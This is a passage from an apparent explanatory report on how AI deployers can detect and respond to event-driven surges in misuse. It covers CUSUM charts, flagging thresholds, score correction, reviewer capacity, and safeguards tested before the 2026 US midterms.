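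A new classifier can change the number of flags overnight. The deployer should run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks, or rescore stored requests with the new one, before comparing this month's count with last month's.

### How CUSUM detects a change

Once a deployer knows what to expect, it could raise an alarm on any day far above the baseline. This works for a sudden jump, such as the one after X added its Grok image-editing button, but it can miss a smaller rise that lasts. The CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence over several days. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories use it to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. The formula is:

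S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is today's number of flags, m is the baseline and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. S_t is the running total, which starts at zero and resets to zero whenever it would become negative. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a limit, h.

Suppose m is 40 flags a day, k is 5 and h is 30. Keeping m constant simplifies the arithmetic.

| Day | Flags | Calculation | S |
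|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 0 + 43 − 45 = −2, so reset | 0 |
| 2 | 52 | 0 + 52 − 45 | 7 |
| 3 | 58 | 7 + 58 − 45 | 20 |
| 4 | 61 | 20 + 61 − 45 | 36 |

The alarm comes on day four, when S passes 30. If flags normally vary with a standard deviation of 10, a common single-day rule (three standard deviations above the baseline) would require more than 70 flags and would not have raised an alarm on any of the four days. CUSUM also estimates when the rise began, which is the day after S was last at zero, in this case day two.

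*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that the best allowance, k, is half the rise the deployer wants to catch. To catch a lasting rise of 10 flags a day, for example, the deployer would set k to 5. A smaller k detects smaller increases but reacts more slowly to large ones.

The limit h sets how much evidence the deployer waits for. With a standard deviation of 10, an approximation that Bourazas gives produces these figures:

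| h | Alarm in the example | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Day three | 21 days |
| 30 | Day four | 119 days |
| 50 | Day five, if that day also has 61 flags | 938 days |

Each extra day of waiting in this example makes false alarms five to eight times rarer. The best limit depends partly on how many charts the deployer runs. A deployer that follows eight kinds of misuse in 50 countries has 400 charts. It should expect more than three false alarms a day at h = 30 and about three a week at h = 50. The English health agency monitored over 12,000 series daily, and its staff assessed the alarms and acted on only a small proportion.

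The figures for false alarms are calculated as if each day's count were independent of the previous day's. Misuse counts probably aren't independent, because a scam group that is busy on Monday is likely to be busy on Tuesday too. In Bourazas's example, a moderate link between successive days cuts the average time to a false alarm from 200 days to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each day's count partly from the previous day's and run CUSUM on the prediction errors.

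### Why counts need a denominator

The four days in the example could also be another kind of false alarm. Suppose the classifier normally flags 40 of 2,000 daily requests about charities, or 2%. When a hurricane arrives, donors, journalists and teachers ask about relief funds. Total requests rise to 2,150, 2,600, 2,900 and 3,050 on the four days. The classifier still flags 2% of requests each day, so the extra flags may be more false positives.

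The same calculation works with rates. Dividing the earlier settings by 2,000 gives m = 2%, k = 0.25 percentage points and h = 1.5 points. During the hurricane, S stays at zero because the rate never exceeds 2.25%. If the number of requests had remained at 2,000, the rates would have been 2.15%, 2.6%, 2.9% and 3.05%, and S would have gone from 0 to 0.35, 1.0 and 1.8, with an alarm on day four as before. Bourazas also gives a version for proportions, which is safer when the number of requests varies a lot, because a rate based on 50 requests varies more by chance than one based on 5,000.

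Rates have the opposite weakness. If misuse doubles while ordinary questions triple, the share of misuse falls by about a third, even though reviewers have twice as much misuse to handle. A deployer should chart both counts and rates. When the count rises but the rate doesn't, reviewers can read a random sample of the new flags to see whether they are real misuse.

A chart of hurricane scams will trigger an alert after every hurricane, so the deployer also needs a chart of scams on all subjects. If only the hurricane chart rises, scammers have probably just switched from other themes to the hurricane, which is called lure substitution.

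### Testing forecasts on past events

Before relying on this system, a deployer should backtest it, which means checking how it would have performed in previous years. Forecasters can easily fool themselves by testing only on events they already know caused trouble. The Alan Turing Institute found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections. A forecaster who predicted interference before every election would score 19 out of 19 on those cases alone, but would raise 93 false alarms across all 112. The deployer should choose events by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as every national election or every hurricane that reached land.

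*Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* shows how to test a detector without giving it hindsight. The researchers used seven and a half years of Ethiopian data to mark the weeks when malaria had risen abnormally. They then ran each detector through the same period, using only the data up to each week. If a deployer fits its baseline on a whole year and then tests whether the detector finds a surge in the middle of that year, the detector is using data that would not have been available when the surge began.

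Forecasts made before an event should be probabilities, such as a 20% chance that confirmed scam attempts will double within a week. The *Brier score* is one way to grade them. For each event, the deployer subtracts the outcome (1 if the surge happened, 0 if not) from the probability and squares the result, then averages these squares. Lower scores are better. For the 112 elections, predicting interference with certainty every time would score 0.83, while giving every election a 17% chance, the overall frequency, would score 0.14.

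A forecast is useful only if it beats a crude rule like the second one. The National Hurricane Center measures this as skill:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Its baseline is a model that uses only past storms and the current storm's motion. By this measure, the centre's two-day forecasts of Atlantic storm paths had a skill of 72% in 2025. A misuse forecaster with a Brier score of 0.10 on the elections would have a skill of about 29%. The deployer should also check that its forecasts are calibrated, so that surges follow about one in five of the events it gave a 20% chance. In 2025 the centre's two-day outlooks for storm formation were generally well calibrated, but its seven-day outlooks underestimated the chance of a storm at the lower probabilities.

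Detectors need different scores from forecasts. Noufaily and colleagues measured how often a system detected an outbreak, how many days it took, and how often it raised an alarm on ordinary days. Even a seemingly good false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. If a year has 20 days of real surges, a detector that raises an alarm on 10% of the other 345 days will produce about 35 false alarms.

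Most deployers have seen too few hurricanes or elections for these scores to be reliable. They can borrow the method Noufaily and colleagues used and add artificial surges of various sizes to real logs from quiet periods. This tests the detector, though it can't show how often real events cause surges.

### Where the procedure fails

After an earthquake or an attack, a deployer has no forecast to score. Fakes can spread within minutes, but a daily chart can't show a surge until the day's count is complete. Hourly counts help if the service is large enough. A deployer can also have reviewers check a sample of requests as soon as a major alert appears, without waiting for CUSUM.

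Some triggers build up too gradually to appear in a calendar of events. In early 2024, American news organisations repeatedly covered rising car-insurance prices. Stemler and Fetterman found that insurance-related words in new domain names became more common from February and peaked in April. They attribute the rise to scammers exploiting the news, but legitimate insurance sellers had the same reason to register names.

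Languages with few users produce too few flags for quick detection. A rise from 40 flags a day to 80 is obvious at once, but a rise from two to four is hard to distinguish from chance, because a stream that averages two flags a day will produce four or more on about one day in seven. The deployer can use weekly counts, which delay the alarm, or combine related countries, which hides where the trouble is. Outside indicators have similar gaps. In the data that Kawaoka and colleagues used, the country-specific domains came only from the United Kingdom, Sweden, Australia and the Pacific island of Niue.

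Privacy rules limit what a deployer can count. The more private form of Anthropic's Clio, for example, drops small groups of conversations, and a surge may begin as one of those groups. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days can't use this year's classifier to rescore conversations from last year's hurricane season. It can still keep daily totals by country and type of misuse, which are enough for a baseline but not for checking whether past conversations were misclassified.

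Keyword lists miss the new words that an event brings into use. For example, "lafire" and "firestorm" were largely absent from disaster-related domain names in December 2024 but prominent a month later. Stemler and Fetterman found this change by profiling each month's names by their most distinctive words and looking for large jumps between months. A deployer would have to make this comparison daily to detect a surge in time. DomainTools' *Scams and Malicious Domains Emerging from Breaking News* (2025) describes a faster method. Researchers asked an AI system to list recent viral events and the words scammers might use for each, then searched new domains for those words. They found fake donation sites and cryptocurrency schemes but did not estimate how many scams the list missed.

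Scam images are even harder to detect, because the prompt may not mention the event and the scammer may not need an AI model. After the Los Angeles fires, BforeAI found at least eight fraudulent fundraising pages that reused old images, including a photograph of a dog with cancer. The scammers didn't use an image generator for these pictures, so even a perfect detector at an AI company would have missed them.

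## Whether to change detection thresholds during an event

A deployer that detects or expects a surge can lower its classifier's threshold to flag more requests. Meta did this after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and its classifiers began removing posts from Israel and Gaza, in every language, on weaker evidence. *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reports that the company was reacting to an exceptional surge in violent posts and wanted to catch more of them where it was short of human reviewers. According to a summary by the Board, the lower thresholds applied to the rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying.

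A surge in misuse is not enough to justify a lower threshold. During some surges a deployer should raise it.

### The rule for flagging a request

A deployer can make two kinds of mistake. If it flags a legitimate request, a user loses time or goes without an answer. If it misses a misuse, someone may lose money or believe a forgery. Let F be the cost of a false positive, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a request with a particular score is misuse. Flagging the request has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

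p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds of misuse. A deployer that considers one miss as bad as 100 false positives should flag any request with odds above 1 to 100, which is a probability of about 1%. Most of the requests it flags at that threshold will be legitimate. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) similarly argues that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

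The odds themselves come from two factors:

odds of misuse given the score = odds before seeing the score × likelihood ratio

The odds that a request is misuse, before seeing its score, depend only on the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common that score is among misuses than among legitimate requests, so it depends on the classifier. If the classifier works as it did before, an event can justify a new threshold only by changing the base rate or the harm done by a missed misuse or a false alarm. Lure substitution changes none of these, so a threshold that covers scams on every subject can stay the same.

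### Two surges that call for opposite changes

A hypothetical deployer receives 100,000 requests a day about aid, charities and insurance claims, of which 100 are misuse. Its classifier catches 80% of the misuse (its recall) and flags 0.5% of legitimate requests (its false positive rate). Lowering the threshold would raise recall to 90% and the false positive rate to 2%.

The table compares a normal day with two hypothetical events. In Case A, a hurricane, legitimate requests rise tenfold and misuse threefold. In Case B, a government opens a relief programme with weak checks, and legitimate requests double while misuse rises tenfold.

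| | Normal day | Case A: hurricane | Case B: relief programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests | 99,900 | 999,000 | 199,800 |
| Misuses | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Misuses caught at the current threshold | 80 | 240 | 800 |
| False positives at the current threshold | 500 | 4,995 | 999 |
| Precision | 14% | 4.6% | 44% |
| Extra misuses caught at the lower threshold | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Extra false positives at the lower threshold | 1,499 | 14,985 | 2,997 |
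| Extra false positives for each extra catch | 150 | 500 | 30 |

If one miss is as bad as 100 false positives, the deployer should lower its threshold for the relief programme but not on a normal day. Lowering it during the hurricane would be even less justified than on a normal day, because misuse has tripled but legitimate requests have grown faster.

The hurricane is a reason to flag less. Suppose a higher threshold would give 75% recall and a 0.3% false positive rate. During the hurricane, it would miss 15 more misuses but wrongly flag 1,998 fewer legitimate requests. That is 133 fewer false flags for each extra miss, so the deployer should adopt it. On a normal day, it would avoid only 40 false flags for each extra miss.

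In a week when 60 misuses a day get through instead of 20, lowering the threshold would stop only 30 of the 60 and would add almost 15,000 false positives a day. A manager may still find it hard to leave the threshold unchanged, but the extra misuse is a good reason to hire reviewers or improve the classifier instead.

The result also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false positive. The event changes which of the two thresholds is better only if the deployer considers a miss 30 to 500 times as bad as a false positive. A deployer that puts the figure at 1,000 should use the lower threshold on all three days, and should have adopted it long before the event. One that puts it at 20 should never use the lower threshold.

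Elections are probably more like the hurricane than the relief programme, because people ask more ordinary political questions around a vote and no published data show misuse rising faster than those questions. The Grok image surge is closer to the relief programme, because the new feature itself attracted much of the misuse.

### What each mistake costs

An event can make both missed misuse and mistaken refusals more harmful. A fake relief fund may take more money from frightened donors, and a survivor who is refused help with an insurance claim has more to lose than someone asking out of curiosity. If both harms double, F / M stays the same and so does the threshold. The Oversight Board pointed out that mistaken removals became more harmful in Gaza because journalists had limited access and the public relied on ordinary people's posts.

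Elkan warns that it is easy to measure costs from inconsistent baselines. For a deployer, the cost of a miss should include only the harm that a flag would have prevented. If the scammer could have reused last year's letter after a refusal, the cost of the miss is small, even if the scam takes a lot of money.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case in which the main concern was failing to catch misuse. Claude Fable 5 shares its underlying model with a system that can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Anthropic therefore set its classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" larger than at any earlier launch. Amazon researchers then found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the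 time but also flags routine coding more often.

In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. A missed detection would therefore have given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, so the cost rule only weakly supports accepting the extra false positives. But Anthropic had another reason to act. The US government had imposed export controls after learning of the technique, and the company had suspended the model for everyone.

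### Correcting scores for a new base rate

Instead of moving the threshold, a deployer can correct the scores. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out a method known as prior-shift correction. With two classes, their formula amounts to this:

corrected odds = original odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

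In the example, the deployer would multiply the odds of misuse by 0.3 during the hurricane and by 5 during the relief programme. A request with a 1% chance of being misuse on a normal day would have a 0.3% chance during the hurricane and a 4.8% chance during the relief programme. The threshold could stay at about 1% throughout.

The deployer usually won't know the new base rate but can estimate it from the scores. It starts with the old rate, corrects every score, and takes the average corrected score as its new estimate. It then repeats the correction with each new estimate until the estimate stops changing. In a simulation with a classifier trained on equal numbers of each class, Saerens and colleagues estimated a true rate of 20% as 21.4%, and a true rate of 10% as 14.7%. On real diabetes data, the correction raised the share of correct classifications from 67.4% to 76.3%. They also devised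 a statistical test of whether the base rate has changed, because correcting scores unnecessarily made them slightly less accurate.

None of these tests used a base rate below 10%. An error of one percentage point matters little at base rates that high, but it would be ten times the deployer's base rate on a normal day.

Correcting for a change in base rate is harder with language models. A deployer can use a general-purpose model as a classifier without training it on examples, which leaves no training base rate to correct from. According to *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), the correction must then start from the base rate implied by the model's scores. Those scores also have to be sound probabilities, because the correction doesn't fix unreliable ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the confidence estimates of Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two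 of the strongest safety classifiers it tested, were less reliable than their accuracy suggested.

Some models return too few different scores to allow fine adjustment of a threshold. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was phishing. Across almost 40,000 emails, Claude gave only 11 different answers and GPT-4o only 10. With Claude's scores, a threshold meant to flag 1% of legitimate emails flagged 4%. The two false positive rates in the table also differ by a factor of four. Averaging three answers from GPT-4o for each email gave finer scores, and recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2% at almost the same false positive rate.

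### When event language changes the classifier's errors

Prior-shift correction assumes that the event changes only the proportions of misuse and legitimate requests, while each kind looks the same as before. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this kind of change prior probability shift. A hurricane can easily make this assumption false. Survivors write urgent appeals for money and mention relief funds that didn't exist a week earlier, so their legitimate requests look more like scams.

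Suppose legitimate requests and misuse both double, to 199,800 and 200. The base rate hasn't changed, but the new wording raises the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.82%. The classifier now flags about 1,800 requests, the same number as during the relief programme, when there were 1,000 misuses. A deployer that uses the old error rates to estimate misuse from the number of flags will get about 1,000 when the true number is 200. It may then lower the threshold and create thousands more false positives.

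Reviewers reading a random sample of 100 flags would find about 44 real cases of misuse during the relief programme, but only about nine when the wording has changed.

Bista and colleagues tested conformal calibration, a way to control false positives more tightly. It compares each new email's score with the scores of 2,000 emails known to be legitimate. With a false positive target of 1%, it flags an email only if fewer than about 1% of the legitimate emails scored at least as high. With Claude's scores, this cut the false positive rate from 4% to 0.8%, while recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

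The method's guarantee depends on new legitimate requests resembling those in the sample. If 3% of the new legitimate requests are of a kind missing from the sample, the false positive rate could rise from 1% to as much as 4%. In the hurricane example, nine out of ten legitimate requests would not have arrived on a normal day, so the guarantee might barely limit the false positive rate. The deployer would need a fresh sample of legitimate requests from the first hours of the event.

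Software can at least warn that scores have changed. The system in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) detected a shift in 694 of 800 tests, with false alarms in 2% to 10% of cases depending on the classifier. But a rise in misuse also changes the scores, so people still need to read a sample after an alarm.

*CrisisFake* provides direct evidence on disaster text, though it tests detectors of AI authorship, not misuse. The researchers took 3,000 real posts from nine disasters and used a language model to make three more versions of each. The model corrected only the spelling and grammar in the first, wrote a new post from the same facts for the second, and added emotion to that new post for the third. The detectors had to separate the original and corrected posts, which counted as human, from the two AI-written versions.

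The detectors did no better than guessing. AUROC, a standard measure, is the probability that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one, so 0.5 is chance. Fourteen combinations of method and model scored between 0.402 and 0.517. The researchers then chose thresholds on posts from other disasters, aiming to flag no more than 5% of human posts. The best of the 14 caught 3.6% of the AI texts and flagged 5.5% of the human ones. Changing the threshold can't fix a detector whose scores don't separate the two groups. One looser threshold caught 99.7% of AI texts but also flagged 99.8% of human posts.

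Retraining one detector on disaster posts raised its AUROC to 0.817, but much of the improvement came from accidental differences in formatting. At distinguishing original posts from factual AI versions, the retrained detector scored 0.733, while a crude classifier that used only seven features, such as hashtags and length, scored 0.784. When the researchers removed these clues and retrained the detector, its score on the same task fell to 0.594.

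Misuse classifiers may do much better than this, because the human and AI posts in *CrisisFake* contained the same facts by design, whereas a scammer's prompt often reveals what the scammer wants. A deployer should still test its classifier on text from past disasters, including some left out of training, before relying on its usual error rates in a new one.

### When reviewers can't keep up

The cost rule assumes that the deployer acts on every flag. If a person has to read each one first, staffing sets a limit. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 flags a day, the event lasts a week, and flags then return to the normal 580 a day:

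| | Flags a day | Backlog after a week | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane, current threshold | 5,235 | 29,645 | 71 |
| Relief programme, current threshold | 1,799 | 5,593 | 13 |
| Relief programme, lower threshold | 4,896 | 27,272 | 65 |

A fake relief fund will usually have taken its money long before a reviewer reaches a flag that is two months old.

The backlog can also reverse the earlier advice about the relief programme. If reviewers read a random 1,000 flags a day at the current threshold, they find about 445 misuses. At the lower threshold, they find only about 184, because real misuse makes up a smaller share of the flags. If they read the highest-scoring flags first, they never reach the extra ones. Lowering the threshold is therefore useful only if the deployer has spare reviewers or acts on some flags automatically.

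Delays become serious even before the flags exceed capacity. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard queueing formula in which the average wait grows with u / (1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. This factor is 1.4 when reviewers are 58% busy, as on the deployer's normal day, and 19 when they are 95% busy. At 100%, the wait grows without limit. The model is about people checking work drafted by AI. It also predicts that busy reviewers will sensibly let more low-risk cases through unread, so if a deployer doesn't decide which cases to skip, its reviewers may make that choice themselves.

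Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a rule for human review that adjusts to the length of the queue. The system sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected loss from relying on the classifier's decision is greater than the loss from delaying other posts, which it estimates from the number of similar posts waiting. In their simulations, this did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion. They also give priority to a few posts that the system knows little about, because the classifier learns only from posts that people have reviewed. During an event, the unfamiliar posts could include the first examples of a new scam.

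A classifier that makes poor yes-or-no decisions can still rank cases usefully. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, and found that 0.29% were hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall, but about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Reviewers reading that group would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 at random.

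The order should also account for severity. A request with a 20% chance of producing a fake donation page that takes $10,000 has an expected harm of $2,000. A request with a 90% chance of producing a fake review that costs someone $100 has a much higher score but an expected harm of only $90. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) tested a similar idea on wrong AI answers, with enough reviewers to check 20% of them. Compared with ranking by risk alone, also considering how serious an error was and whether a reviewer could fix it lowered one of two measures of remaining error from 0.88 to 0.72 and barely changed the other.

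Spare reviewers in one language can't always help with another. Facebook assigns users' reports and classifier flags to queues by attributes such as the type of violation and the market, according to *QUEST* (2021). In simulations by Tonneau and colleagues, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent much of the exposure to hateful tweets in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. A hurricane in Haiti could overwhelm a deployer's Haitian Creole reviewers while its English reviewers had little to do.

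### Alternatives to a single threshold

A deployer can lower the threshold for just the accounts that behave suspiciously. Suppose that during the hurricane, accounts that draft applications in several people's names send 60% of the misuse but only 10% of the legitimate requests, mostly from aid workers and accountants. Lowering the threshold for these accounts would catch 18 more misuses, with 83 extra false positives for each. For all other accounts, the same change would add 1,124 false positives per extra catch. If a miss is as bad as 100 false positives, the deployer should lower the threshold for the first group but not for everyone.

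This calculation works only if the classifier's scores don't already reflect the account's behaviour. Otherwise, the deployer would count the same evidence twice. *CrisisFake* also recommends looking at account history and coordination between accounts, since the text of a post revealed so little.

Thresholds can also vary by type of output, because some misses do more harm than others. Elkan gives an example in which a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. If the bank approves the payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the payment is honest. By these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment only if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. When a relief programme opens, a deployer could likewise set a lower threshold for payslips and bank statements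 than for letters, and the rest of its users would notice no change.

A third option is to give each range of scores its own response. Bista and colleagues let most emails through, send suspicious ones to an analyst or a specialist, and automatically block only the most suspicious, with a block that staff can undo. They allow up to 10% of legitimate emails to be reviewed or blocked. On the hurricane day, that limit could allow 99,900 legitimate requests to be flagged when the team can read only 1,000, so the deployer would have to set a much lower limit for review.

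False positives do less harm when the response is milder, which justifies flagging more requests. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the user gets an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. If that is a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal, a miss that was as bad as 100 mistaken refusals is as bad as 500 mistaken switches to the older model. The lower threshold would then do just as much good as harm during the hurricane, provided that switching models prevented as much misuse as refusing. That may be true of hacking, where the older model is less capable. But an older model can still write a good fake charity appeal, so sending a scammer to it would prevent very little.

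## Which measures to prepare before an event

A deployer that has set its thresholds still has to decide how to handle requests above them. It could switch users to an older model, and the table lists seven other measures, from least to most restrictive. The building times are rough estimates for a company that already has classifiers and reviewers. Several are longer than the few days' notice that a storm forecast gives, so work on those measures has to start before a storm is forecast.

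| Measure | What it prevents | Whom it burdens | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to official sources | Some people falling for fakes because they can't find reliable information | Almost nobody | Weeks |
| Provenance marks | AI images passing as photographs, if somebody checks | Almost nobody | Months |
| Extra monitoring and staff | Long runs of misuse by the same accounts | Reviewers, and users whose conversations they read | Weeks to move trained staff, months to hire |
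| Stylised instead of realistic images | Invented scenes passing as photographs | People who need realism, such as film-makers | Weeks to months |
| Rate limits | Production in bulk | Aid workers and other heavy users | Days, if the service already counts requests by account |
| Refusal of a class of requests | Whatever the classifier recognises as belonging to the class | Everyone with a good reason to ask | Days to write, weeks to test |
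| Withdrawal of a feature | All misuse of that feature on that service | Everyone who uses it | Hours, if engineers have already built a switch |

### Links, marks and reviewers

Links to official sources make reliable information easier to find, but they don't stop anyone from misusing a model. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) describes a pop-up that offered American users who asked about voting a link to TurboVote, a non-partisan service. The company started its election work in July 2023, 16 months before the presidential vote, and expected the pop-up to take a few weeks to reach users. It launched Claude in Europe only in May 2024, and announced a European version of the pop-up on 28 May, nine days before voting for the European Parliament began.

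OpenAI added voting information to ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms, with links to election offices and live vote counts from the Associated Press, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). States United, an American group that works on election rules, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections in six states from the preceding autumn and winter. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its answers, and Google's AI in 55.6%.

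A link doesn't correct a wrong answer printed beside it. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR on a study of seven chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

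The official page a chatbot links to can also disappear. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said that many of the broken links chatbots gave in the centre's tests led to government sources, and that the administration had taken a lot of those pages down. A deployer therefore needs someone to check its links throughout an event.

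Provenance marks record that an image came from an AI tool. OpenAI attaches metadata about how an image was made, in a common format called C2PA, but people can strip it out. It has also adopted SynthID, an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot. A California law in force since 2 August 2026 requires companies to put provenance information in the images they generate. Norden points out that the law lets each company use marks that other companies' tools can't read. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots didn't check for the marks.

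For now, the marks are more useful to fact-checkers than to voters. If the picture of the girl with the puppy had carried a mark, VERIFY might have been able to tell which company's tool made it. The mark would have made no difference to sharers like Amy Kremer, who didn't care where the picture came from.

Extra monitoring depends mostly on people. A company can move its own employees to a crisis, but Brookings notes that it can't do this with the volunteers who write Community Notes. More volunteers may join during a war without producing corrections any sooner. Meta has adopted the same volunteer system but still runs an Election Operations Center, according to EconoTimes. *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes how Anthropic worked through scenarios of possible abuse before the 2024 US vote. Anthropic also coordinated with Amazon and Google, whose cloud services offer its models to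 their own customers. A deployer that watches only its own app could miss misuse through such a partner.

### Changing, limiting or refusing the output

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would produce cartoon-like illustrations when users asked for scenes of election interference or for images that might discourage voting. This measure helps even when the user's intent is unknown, because satirists still get a picture and few people would mistake a forger's picture for a photograph.

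A similar rule for flood rescues could have kept the girl with the puppy from passing as a real survivor, even if the prompt never mentioned a hurricane. The rule would have made little difference to an author who wanted the scene for a picture book, but it would be more of a nuisance to film-makers or people who train rescue crews.

Rate limits help against misuse that depends on volume, but not against a single fake that millions of people see. Suppose a deployer lets each account draft disaster-aid applications in at most 20 different names a day. A family needs one or two, while an aid worker in a shelter might need 40 and would have to ask for an exemption. A fraudster who wants 300 would have to run 15 accounts, and nearly identical requests from 15 accounts form the kind of pattern that Anthropic's Clio can find.

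Google went further in 2024 and restricted which election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer. That restriction has apparently ended or become much narrower. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a study published in May 2026 by the company Forum AI found factual errors in nearly 36% of the election answers from Gemini and three other chatbots. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) describes tests by the campaign group Ekō in which four chatbots, including Gemini, gave users false or misleading information and recommended candidates. The October study that McQue reported also tested Gemini on voters' questions. These results don't show when Google changed its policy or which questions Gemini still declines.

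The old policy would have helped somewhat in the midterms. On 20 October, a video appeared that falsely accused Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A chatbot that refused questions about candidates would not have repeated them, but it also couldn't have told voters that the video was fake.

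A model can answer harmful requests or refuse legitimate ones, so a deployer has to test for both failures. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 599.

These are good scores, but 300 requests is a small sample. Even with no errors in 300 legitimate requests, the true rate of mistaken refusals could plausibly be as high as 1%. On the hypothetical hurricane day, with 999,000 legitimate requests, that would mean almost 10,000 mistaken refusals. The models also did worse in simulated influence operations lasting several turns of conversation, where Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%.

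The most restrictive measure is to withdraw a feature or never offer it. Anthropic listed text-only output among its election safeguards in 2024, since Claude couldn't generate images, audio or video. X either had no way ready to switch off Grok's image feature or didn't use it. Two weeks after the surge in Grok images began, X announced that users could no longer undress real people in pictures. At the campaign group's estimated rate, switching the feature off on the second day would have prevented most of the sexualised images.

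X has one more measure that a company without a social network can't copy. During the Iran war, it announced that creators who posted AI-generated videos of the conflict without disclosing that they were AI-generated would lose their share of revenue for 90 days. This should discourage opportunists seeking money, but not a government trying to influence a war. Enforcement relies on metadata, which people can remove, and on Community Notes that raters have found helpful. Brookings describes such notes as rare.

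### Tests of image generators before the midterms

The Brennan Center tested six image generators in spring 2026, and all six made fake election material. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes some of the results, including a picture of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a fake federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The centre published its findings in early August, about twelve weeks before the vote, and contacted all the major AI companies the same day. Norden said that everyone had so far been willing to talk.

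In October the researchers reran the image tests. ChatGPT now consistently drew cartoons in response to prompts about election fraud, whereas before it had occasionally produced realistic fakes. Gemini's images had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark, though they kept the invisible one. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting, which it had refused to do in April, though some of the text was garbled. The other three had changed little. The title of the report on the rerun, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026), therefore fits two of the six companies.

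A week later, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. NewsGuard and the Brennan Center tested different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Brennan Center's. OpenAI had promised cartoons for requests involving election interference or images that discourage voting, and an embarrassing picture of a candidate may be neither. The new generator may also behave differently from the one the Brennan Center tested. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) found that ChatGPT's new generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with false stories about European leaders.

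Earlier tests give some idea of how safeguards have changed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* ran 160 tests on four image generators before the 2024 US election, and 41% produced election disinformation. NewsGuard tested three generators with 20 false news stories. Grok illustrated 16, Midjourney nine and OpenAI's DALL-E two. Each group chose its own prompts, so their percentages can't be compared to show a trend. However, ChatGPT's safeguard against images of election fraud weakened between elections. It refused to draw ballot stuffing in August 2024 (Michigan Public, 2024), but by spring 2026 it sometimes produced realistic images of election fraud.

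Deployers don't always prepare early, even for an event whose date is known years ahead. OpenAI announced its cartoon rule for the midterms a day after early voting began in Texas. The rule may have taken effect some days earlier, since the Brennan Center saw its effects in tests that month. It was the only clear improvement among six companies, all of which had had the whole summer to prepare.

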